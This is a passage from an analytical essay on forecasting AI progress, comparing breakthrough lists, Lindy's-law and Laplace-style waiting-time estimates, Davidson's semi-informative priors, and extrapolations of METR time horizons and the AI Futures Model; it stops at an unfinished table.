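Good evidence suggests that list-makers drop smaller advances as time passes. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was revived in 1986, during the 43-year gap. Baciak and colleagues treat that revival as the start of an era, and including it would split the gap into 19 and 24 years. BERT lost prominence much faster. In 2019 Quanta Magazine credited it with a revolution, so someone writing a list that year might have chosen 2012, 2017 and 2018, with gaps of five years and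 one year. None of the later lists gives BERT its own entry, and in them the gap after the transformer is three to five years rather than one.

This forgetting alone can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a field makes a major advance every six years, in years 0, 6, 12 and 18, and a minor one in each of the remaining years. Someone writing in year 23 remembers all the major advances but only the last three minor ones. Their list has gaps of 6, 6, 6, 3, 1 and 1 years, even though the pace of advances never changed.

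A fixed rule for what counts as a breakthrough would reduce the bias. Morris offers one: each breakthrough let developers train models on a new source of data at scale. Deep networks used a large collection of labelled images, transformers used the text of the web, chatbots used human ratings, and reasoning models used programs that check answers. Coding agents and the mathematical results seem to rely on the same kind of automatic checking as reasoning models, so they would probably not count as new breakthroughs under this rule. The gap since o1 in September 2024 would then be almost 27 months so far, longer than the 21 months between ChatGPT and o1.

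Even this rule depends on dating a method from its first large-scale use. Morris notes that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models goes back to techniques from 1992. Dating methods from when their ideas first appeared would put reasoning models 25 years before the transformer.

### The case that progress is continuous

Many researchers think the spacing of breakthroughs is the wrong thing to measure, because most progress comes from small improvements that accumulate steadily. New methods also tend to start out weak. Attention had been improving translation systems for about three years before the transformer dropped recurrence and convolution, and the transformer paper combined several ideas.

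Small improvements can add up to a large one. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate changes, which together affected almost every part of the system. The average speedup was about 14% per change, and hardly any of the changes would count as a breakthrough. Morris describes another case in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer until it performed about as well on the same data. If this result holds more widely, the transformer's date matters less than the date when developers began training on the web.

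On this view, some apparent jumps are steady progress that arrives in batches. Companies test ideas on small models and only occasionally train a large one, so a single release can contain years of work. gw explains OpenAI's 2026 break this way. Labels can also make a gradual change look like one event. Epoch AI warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is somewhat imprecise, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

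The main reply is that designs can change abruptly even when performance doesn't. A new design often comes from a different line of research, starts out worse than the established one, and takes over once it is slightly better. The best performance on record then rises smoothly even though the technology behind it is new. Performance also sometimes changes quickly. After 2014, neural networks overtook the older, hand-designed translation systems within a few years. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 less than a month after the base model it came from, but the improvement was about as large as a year of progress at the earlier rate.

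Baciak and colleagues go further and argue that AI progress consists of long periods of stasis broken by sudden leaps. They cite Ho and colleagues' April 2024 breakpoint as independent evidence. But the ECI was already rising by about 8 points a year before that date, so it was not in stasis, and it rose steadily afterwards.

They also propose a formula for detecting a leap. It measures how evenly use is spread over different AI systems, as

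H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of system i. H is 0 if everyone uses one system and 1.39 if four systems have equal shares. A leap occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate. Baciak and colleagues have not yet tested this on real data or set the critical rate, and that rate would determine how many leaps they find. The formula also tracks the market more than capability. If one excellent new product replaced four equal rivals, H would fall and the formula would detect nothing.

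### Sudden leaps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the most thorough study of whether technology advances in leaps. It covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It classes a record that arrived 10 to 100 years ahead of the previous trend as a moderate discontinuity, and one that arrived more than 100 years ahead as a large one. It also marks a jump as robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

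They found 63 events that caused a discontinuity of at least ten years. Only 15 of these were robust, and ten of those were also large. One of the ten was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the energy of the same weight of TNT, and in 1945 this jumped to about 4,500 times.

The average trend had a large robust discontinuity only about once every thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. At that rate, the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used would together have one such jump about every 26 years, if the benchmarks were independent.

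Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. It collected around 90 suggestions, many from social media and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have a big discontinuity. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50 (8%) would have a large robust discontinuity, compared with 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts study. A commenter who described how AI Impacts selected its cases thought that even 8% might be too high.

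The two AI trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were smooth. AlexNet, the start of modern deep learning on two of the three lists, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was very short. Computer chess progressed so evenly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out. In general, a breakthrough's fame was a poor guide to whether it departed sharply from the trend. The study reports that penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity in deaths from syphilis.

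Most jumps in language models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, also fall far short of the ten-year bar. Mathematics might be an exception. AI systems solved 32 much-discussed problems in six months, which was more than 33 years early at the average pace from 1992 to 2025, but only seven and a half years early at the pace of the best earlier year.

AI Impacts had the same difficulty with the Great Eastern, an enormous Victorian steamship. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

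Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual improvement can cause a real leap. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold when they became reliable enough to finish whole tasks. The continuity argument is right about the technology in such cases, but users still experience a sudden change.

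The study offers little evidence that leaps are becoming more frequent. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, but better records could explain that, and Grace saw no obvious increase since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. Leaps tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fourteen of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but reasoning models fit the pattern, since they seem to have brought both a jump and a steeper trend.

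### Intervals for a fixed amount of progress

It is possible to measure intervals without naming any breakthroughs. One way is to time how long each model holds the top score. Epoch AI reports that the longest lead on the ECI after GPT-4's year at the top was o1's, at a little over three months. However, leads also get shorter when more companies compete or release models more often. The time needed for a fixed amount of progress is a better measure:

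| Measure | Amount of progress | Time at the earlier rate | Time at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | 10 points | 15 months | 8 months |
| ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 10 points | 20 months | 9 months |
| METR's time horizon, before and after 2024 | Tenfold | 25 months | 12 months |
| OpenAI's loss, before and after February 2026 | 0.1 | 55 months | 8 months |

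The third row uses growth rates from the post *METR Time Horizons*, which estimated that horizons grew about threefold per year before 2024 and were growing tenfold per year by early 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months from November 2026 also equals about tenfold growth per year.

In the first three rows, the time needed for a given amount of progress falls by about half. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, which would shorten the time by only 29%. Different dates and measures therefore give a reduction of roughly 30% to 60% around 2024, at least for programming, mathematics and similar tasks. The figure for OpenAI's loss is much less certain, because it comes from one company and depends heavily on how slow progress appears in the earlier years.

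It is less clear whether the intervals have shortened again since late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.4 times for all developers, which would cut the time to gain 10 ECI points from about nine months to six. But the best public scores rose at nearly the same rate after August 2025 as before, at least until June 2026.

The gaps between new training methods are the most consistent of the gaps between named breakthroughs. All three lists put about five years between the transformer and chatbots, and about two years between chatbots and reasoning models. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend. The later gaps, of about 14 and 6 months, are still fairly short if other dates are used, but they exist only if we count new uses, as well as new methods, as breakthroughs.

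## Forecasting the next breakthrough from the time already elapsed

The simplest forecast of the next breakthrough uses only the time since the last one. In December 2026, it gives a median wait of nine and a half years if the last breakthrough was the transformer, but a little over two years if it was OpenAI's first reasoning models. Forecasters can use more of the historical record by counting several past breakthroughs, or by measuring research effort instead of years, but the forecast still depends heavily on which events they treat as comparable.

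### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's account of seeing the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that because he had come at no special time, there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall would last another 24 years if a quarter of its existence had passed, or another two years and eight months if three quarters had. It came down 20 years later, within that range. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) turned the idea into a general method.

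The same reasoning works for the gap between two breakthroughs. Suppose the last one happened a years ago. If today is a random moment in the gap, the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The next breakthrough is more than t years away only if that share is below a/(a + t), so

P(no breakthrough in the next t years) = a/(a + t).

This gives the whole forecast range:

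| Chance that the breakthrough has happened | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | a/19 | a/3 | a | 3a | 19a |

The result is a version of Lindy's law, the rule that something will last about as much longer as it has already lasted. The law is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run.

"About as long again" can refer to the median or the mean, and the two give different forecasts. In Gott's formula, the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed, a, but the mean is infinite because very long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead defines Lindy's law by the mean. If the mean remaining wait equals a, the chance of no event in the next t years becomes (a/(a + t))², and the median falls to 0.41a. Nine years without a breakthrough then imply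 a median remaining wait of 3.7 years instead of nine.

### Alexander's nine and three years

Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten used Lindy's law against a common argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. The argument is that AGI must be far off because language models can never become AGI, so someone would first have to find a new approach. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so Alexander put the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years, with a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait was 16 years, with a 25% chance within five.

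The arithmetic is right, since a third of nine is three and a third of 16 is a little over five. Alexander also correctly warns against halving the median to get the 25th percentile, because half of nine years is the 33rd percentile.

These dates are for the discovery of a new approach, and AGI could take longer. But Alexander thinks that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that a leading company could now quickly give a new method enough computing power.

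An earlier post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to the growth of AI capabilities. Taking 2019 as the start of the current trend, Alexander gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, which matches 2/(7 + 2). But the formula can't be used to predict whether progress would then slow down or speed up.

### Four starting dates

The next table repeats the calculation for early December 2026. The dates are approximate.

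| Starting event | Years elapsed | 5% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.5 | June 2027 | Early 2030 | Mid-2036 | 2207 |
| GPT-3 | 6.5 | April 2027 | Early 2029 | Mid-2033 | 2150 |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 | February 2027 | April 2028 | December 2030 | 2102 |
| o1 | 2.2 | January 2027 | September 2027 | Early 2029 | 2068 |

Counting from o1 instead of the transformer brings the median forward by more than seven years. Counting from a later start, the unit distance result of May 2026, brings it forward again and gives a median wait of six and a half months.

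The rows are forecasts of different kinds of breakthrough, so they do not contradict each other. The transformer is a sensible starting point for forecasting a new network design that nearly all developers adopt. GPT-3 is a sensible one for a model so large that it shows new abilities, ChatGPT for a product that changes the public's view of AI, and o1 for a new way of training. A new way of training could easily arrive in 2028 and a successor to the transformer in 2040.

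### Dating both events the same way

A forecaster who measures elapsed time from the publication of a paper also has to forecast the publication of a paper. Counting from the transformer paper gives a median of mid-2036 for the next such advance, while counting from the public's reaction to ChatGPT gives December 2030. Treating both dates as forecasts for the same breakthrough would imply that the public will probably react to it more than five years before it is published.

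A forecast that counts from 2017 should account for the possibility that a comparable paper has been published since then but not yet recognized. If recognition takes five and a half years, as it took the public to recognize the transformer, observers in December 2026 can rule out such a paper only up to mid-2021. That gives four years in which no such paper appeared, followed by five and a half years in which one may have. By Gott's formula, the chance that none appeared in the later period is 4/(4 + 5.5), or 42%, so the chance that the next transformer has already been published is 58%. The median publication date moves back to mid-2025. Adding the recognition lag gives December 2030, which agrees with the forecast based on the public's reaction.

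In general, the chance that an unrecognised breakthrough has already happened is the time it takes to recognise one divided by the time since the last known breakthrough. Many specialists took about 16 months to accept the transformer, which would make the chance 14%. They took about half a year to accept reasoning models, which would make it 5%.

The shorter lags are more plausible today, since far more people are looking for the next advance and companies can test a promising idea on a large scale almost immediately. Secrecy can lengthen the lag, since a company may have a new method working for months before outsiders know about it. A useful idea can also go unused for years. Alexander expects that if scaling stops working, companies will try proposals they already have, so the next major approach may already be in one of many neglected papers.

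### Things with a typical lifespan

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports a test of the method on 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day the 1993 paper came out. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% range, which runs from 1/39 to 39 times a show's age. The same range was right for 295 of 313 world leaders and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

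These results are less impressive than they look, as Caves had already argued. For a show that has run for a year, the 95% range goes from nine days to 39 years, and almost anyone could be right with a range that wide. The formula does worse when someone has to bet on the long waits it predicts. It gives a woman turning 50 a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

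Caves attributes the error to ignoring available information. Using the formula is equivalent to assuming that the chance of something ending in any short period is the length of that period divided by the thing's current age. This is reasonable only if the forecaster knows of no typical lifespan, but everyone knows roughly how long people live. In January 2000 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott later objected that the formula is meant for a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition.

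Both arguments apply to AI. A training run takes months and a doctorate takes years, so researchers have some idea of how long new methods take to develop. If research continues at anything like its present scale, few of them would put the chance that the transformer has no successor before 2207 as high as 5%. The upper end of the range is therefore the least believable part of the forecast. Gott's objection also applies, because choosing o1 just because it is recent is like picking the youngest dog.

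Gott also refuses to use the formula at weddings, because guests come to see the marriage begin. Similarly, many people ask about the next AI breakthrough because one has just happened. If they ask a week later, the formula gives a median wait of one week.

The formula also makes a breakthrough less likely as the wait goes on, which seems odd for a growing field. Nine and a half years after the transformer, the chance of a successor within a year is about 10%. If there is still none after 19 years, it is 5%. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this pattern can arise even when the true rate of events is constant or rising, as long as the forecaster doesn't know the rate, because a long wait is then evidence that the rate was low all along.

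### Counting several breakthroughs

A forecaster who has data on several past events can estimate the rate more directly, and Gott accepts that such data can give narrower ranges. In May 1993, the formula predicted that President Clinton would remain in office for another 3 to 4,953 days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days.

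Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, assume that events occur at random, at a constant but unknown rate. Before looking at the record, they make the probability of each rate proportional to 1/rate. A rate between 0.01 and 0.1 events a year is then as likely as one between 0.1 and 1, and it makes no difference whether the forecaster counts in months or years. For any particular rate λ, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates, weighted by how well they fit n events in T years, gives

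P(no event in the next t years) = (T/(T + t))ⁿ.

Suppose, for example, that the period starts with deep learning in 2010. Alexander's list then has three later advances, in 2017, 2022 and 2024. Deep learning doesn't count towards n, because the forecaster chose the period to begin with it. With n = 3 and T = 16, the median wait for the next advance is 4.2 years, which ends in early 2031. There is a 25% chance of another such advance within 1.6 years and a 95% chance within 27 years.

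Including earlier events can change a forecast noticeably. In one of Sevilla and Erdil's examples, the last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile was seven years ago, which by itself gives a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years. Adding the two earlier earthquakes raises the chance to 62%.

If nothing has happened since the starting event, n is zero and the formula wrongly makes another event impossible. In that case, Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event, which turns the formula into Gott's. They recommend adding it in every case for consistency. For Alexander's list, this makes n = 4 and shortens the median by more than a year, to 3.0 years.

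The formula also ignores the spacing of the events, so the forecast would be the same if all three advances had come in 2011. Someone who thinks breakthroughs are speeding up could count only recent years. That makes little difference here, because two events in the nine and a half years since the transformer give a median of 3.9 years.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), offers a way to include that expectation. The report forecasts AGI, but its method also works for other events.

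Davidson starts with Laplace's rule, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If every year since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is 20%. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, both far too high for such an ambitious project.

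Davidson's solution is to choose the probability of success on the first trial. The forecaster also chooses the starting date, the definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of no success in the next t trials after a failures is

(N − 1 + a)/(N − 1 + a + t).

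Setting the first-trial probability to 1/N is equivalent to adding N − 1 failures to the record in Gott's formula. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for AGI is about 1/300 a year, which adds 299 failures to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, for a total of 363. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% under Gott's original formula to 16/379, or 4.2%.

The extra failures also make the starting date less important. If a forecaster had initially given each of the four kinds of advance in the earlier table an even chance of arriving within ten years, every median would be ten years longer. The longest would then be 19.5 years and the shortest 12.2, a ratio of 1.6 instead of more than four. Davidson found the same effect for AGI. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but from 20% to 43% with Laplace's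 1/2.

The weak point is the choice of N. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious research projects took, how often technology has transformed work, and how quickly mathematicians have settled notable conjectures, and describes all these arguments as fairly weak. A reader of the summary *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that the idea of a clear-cut first trial makes no sense. Davidson can partly answer this, because a forecaster can fix the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years and get the same forecast whether trials are monthly or yearly. But the forecaster still has to choose that chance, and the history of breakthroughs in language models is so short that two reasonable people could easily choose values that differ several-fold.

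### More researchers and harder ideas

Counting calendar years treats 2018 and 2026 alike, although far more people and computers worked on AI in 2026. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects that technology presumably improves over time, making success more likely. Davidson examined models in which AGI requires several steps, and found that the chance of success per trial was very low at first, then rose to a peak and slowly declined. One such model agreed with the simpler method to within a factor of two after a few decades, but this gives little support to forecasts based on a few years.

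Davidson's better definition of a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. A person's year of work then counts for less as the field grows, which allows for the easy ideas running out. If total research grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of trials per year and the rate of breakthroughs stay constant. Davidson assumed that a research field normally grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research grows by 11%, which gives AI about two and a half times as many trials a year. This raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%. Defining trials by the computing power used in the largest training run raised it to 15%.

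The table applies different ways of counting effort to the wait for a successor to the transformer, using Gott's formula in each case.

| How research counts | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Every calendar year counts equally | 9.5 years |
| Every researcher-year counts equally, with research growing 11% a year | 4.7 years |
| Every researcher-year counts equally, with research growing 21% a year | 3.2 years |
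| Every 1% increase in total research counts equally, with steady growth | 9.5 years |
| The same, but with twice as many 1% increases a year from now on | 4.8 years |

If ideas do not get harder to find, growth in research cuts the wait by half or more. If they do, steady growth only keeps the wait from getting longer, and growth must speed up to shorten it. Alexander expects growth to speed up because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly do research. He therefore treats the Lindy's law estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

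That conclusion is too strong, partly because most of the additional researchers may not be looking for a successor to the transformer. Alexander argues in the same post that leading companies won't risk a new approach while language models still improve with scale. If he is right, the wait could be longer than Lindy's law implies. The argument for a shorter wait is stronger for new training methods, which companies have good reason to look for now.

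A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* considers growth in the number of people asking when the next breakthrough will come. If that number keeps doubling until the breakthrough happens, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling time before it. The median wait would then be one doubling time, however long ago the last breakthrough was. But this treats a forecaster as a random member of that group, and someone who knows the year and the state of the field has better evidence to use.

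Events in mathematics are a more serious challenge to all these methods. One of Davidson's sources for N was the finding that a notable open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any year. At that rate, 100 open problems would produce 0.3 solutions in six months, compared with the 32 that djbinder counted in 2026. The two sets of problems differ, but not by enough to explain a hundredfold gap. A rate that held for decades can change within months when a powerful new tool arrives, and the elapsed time can't be used to predict that change. If AI ever speeds up the search for new AI methods as much, every forecast in this section will predict breakthroughs far too late.

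### Which events to count

The constant-rate formula shows how much the forecast depends on which events are counted. Each row uses the record up to December 2026, and all waits are in years.

| Start | Later events counted | n | T | 25% chance within | Median | 95% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Transformer, chatbots, reasoning models | 3 | 16 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 27 |
| Transformer | Chatbots, reasoning models | 2 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 33 |
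| Transformer | GPT-3, ChatGPT, reasoning models, coding agents, mathematics | 5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Transformer | The same five and BERT | 6 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 |

Counting smaller events shortens the forecast wait, but only for another event of that size. Counting every new leader on the ECI, for example, would give a wait of weeks but would not help forecast the next advance as large as the transformer. The first two rows are also less affected by the omission of older minor advances from lists, because they count only new methods that nearly every leading developer adopted. Their medians of about four years are the most defensible figures here, though faster research could shorten the wait.

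A forecaster can reduce the arbitrariness by writing down in advance what would count as a breakthrough, but this is hard to do precisely. One example is *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. One saved set of prices implies a 75% chance of a release by the end of 2026. The question is described on the market as "fuzzy", and the criterion is a significant advance of a different kind, comparable to a near-infinite context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or an autonomous agent. The coding agents of late 2025 arguably meet the second condition, but a trader who sees them as reasoning models with better tools would say that the next paradigm has yet to arrive, even while agreeing with other traders about everything that has happened since o1.

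## Forecasting milestone dates by extending a trend

Extending a trend in model performance gives a date for reaching a specific level, such as finishing tasks that take a person a month. Unlike a forecast from elapsed time, it accounts for how fast models are improving between breakthroughs. The arithmetic is simple, but forecasters disagree about which rate of improvement to assume and whether it will last.

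### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, then

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value).

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target time horizon divided by the current one. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so its time horizon was about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would take 27 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 15 months if the doubling time were four months.

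METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the choice of starting value matters even more than the choice of doubling time:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months per doubling | Date at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | Start of 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

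The doubling time matters more for distant targets because an error in it adds up with every doubling. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours, so choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of four moves the forecast date back by 22 months, compared with 11 for the working month. If the true horizon is half the estimate, however, every target arrives one doubling time late, regardless of distance.

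As with Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was imprecise, with error bars running from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) stressed that readers should take its error bars literally. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from a line through many models instead of the latest point. Assuming that success falls with task length at the same rate for every model also helps, because it prevents one unusually flat curve from inflating a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that a method with this assumption predicted better than METR's on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

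Neither remedy removes an error that affects all models. ErnestScribbler considered a consistent error in human working times that would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would move the forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months.

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a working month. Even at four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would not reach a working month until mid-2028.

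The forecast can also start from Faisal's figures for November 2026: a horizon of about a working week (40 hours) and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Reaching a working month from there takes 2.1 doublings, which puts the 50% date around the middle of 2027.

### Which slope to extend

After a breakpoint, a forecaster can keep the new slope, return to the old one, or choose something in between. These dates all start from 12 hours in February 2026:

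| Assumption | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months per doubling throughout | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months per doubling for one year, then 7 | August 2027 | Late 2029 |
| 5.5 months per doubling throughout | November 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months per doubling throughout | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a median doubling time of 5.5 months until spring 2026, halfway between the two slopes. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median to 4 months and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's revised task suite had shown a faster trend, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had stayed on it.

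An average is reasonable if the true pace could lie anywhere between the two slopes. It is misleading if the pace will either hold or fall back to the slower slope, because the working-month milestone would then arrive in May 2027 or spring 2028, and the averaged forecast of November 2027 matches neither date. Giving each slope a probability and reporting both dates is more informative.

### The case that the faster pace is temporary

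Kokotajlo explained in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) why the pace might fall back. In 2024 companies began to expand reinforcement learning, which they could do quickly because it used very little computing power compared with pretraining. If pretraining uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses one, expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold expansion raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of computing power.

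On this view, models keep their gains, but growth returns to the old rate. Two years at four months per doubling produce six doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate. Horizons end up about six times as long as they would have been, which puts them permanently 18 months ahead of the old trend.

Kokotajlo also considered the opposite explanation, that the faster pace was the start of an upward curve in the trend. The trend should eventually curve upwards because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Kokotajlo thought this explanation was plausible but unlikely, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too, and there is no similar reason to expect their trends to curve upwards.

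In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected progress to start slowing to its old rate at about that time. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows that this had not happened by November 2026, at least on software tasks. The argument may still be right that gains from reinforcement learning are fading, because faster progress in pretraining could have made up for the loss. In that case, the fast trend will last only if companies keep finding something new to scale up.

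### An S-curve instead of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to level off.

That result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts nine times as much as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by 100%. The last few models therefore largely determine the shape of the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for any model.

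METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In this case, the implied ceiling soon proved too low. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after the steepest point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours, or about seven hours on METR's newer task suite. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that same month.

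Their other model is more interesting because it includes a reason for growth to stop. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The base-model curve was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to be steepest in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

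Ge and colleagues also proved that a series of staggered S-curves, multiplied together, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. For example, suppose each new technique makes horizons 16 times as long over two years and then stops helping. If a new technique arrives every two years, the horizon keeps doubling every six months, but growth stops if the next one never arrives. Anyone who extends the exponential therefore assumes that breakthroughs will keep coming.

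Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line. By November 2026 there was no sign of the levelling off that the model predicted for the summer. That counts against its dates, but a new technique may have arrived in time to prevent the slowdown.

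### The AI Futures Model

Longer forecasts also have to allow for AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Model does this for a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
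| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks |

The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It then adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a range of forecast dates for each milestone.

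Forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling is assumed to be easier than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was 2029. With a constant doubling time and everything else unchanged, it moved to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

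The model's next stage after coding covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's settings, in 38% of simulations, better taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so progress also depended on more computing power.

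By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

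### METR's simpler model

METR's Thomas Kwa objected to this dependence on time horizons. Changing the single parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and left out time horizons.

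The model forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)ᵛ

C is computing power, and S measures how efficiently software uses it. E is the value of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further progress leads to more automation. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold.

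These inputs are enough for a rough date. Going from 37.5% to 99% multiplies the left-hand side by 165. At the initial rates, C × S grows 13-fold a year, so the time needed depends on v:

| Value of 1/v | Growth in C × S needed | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
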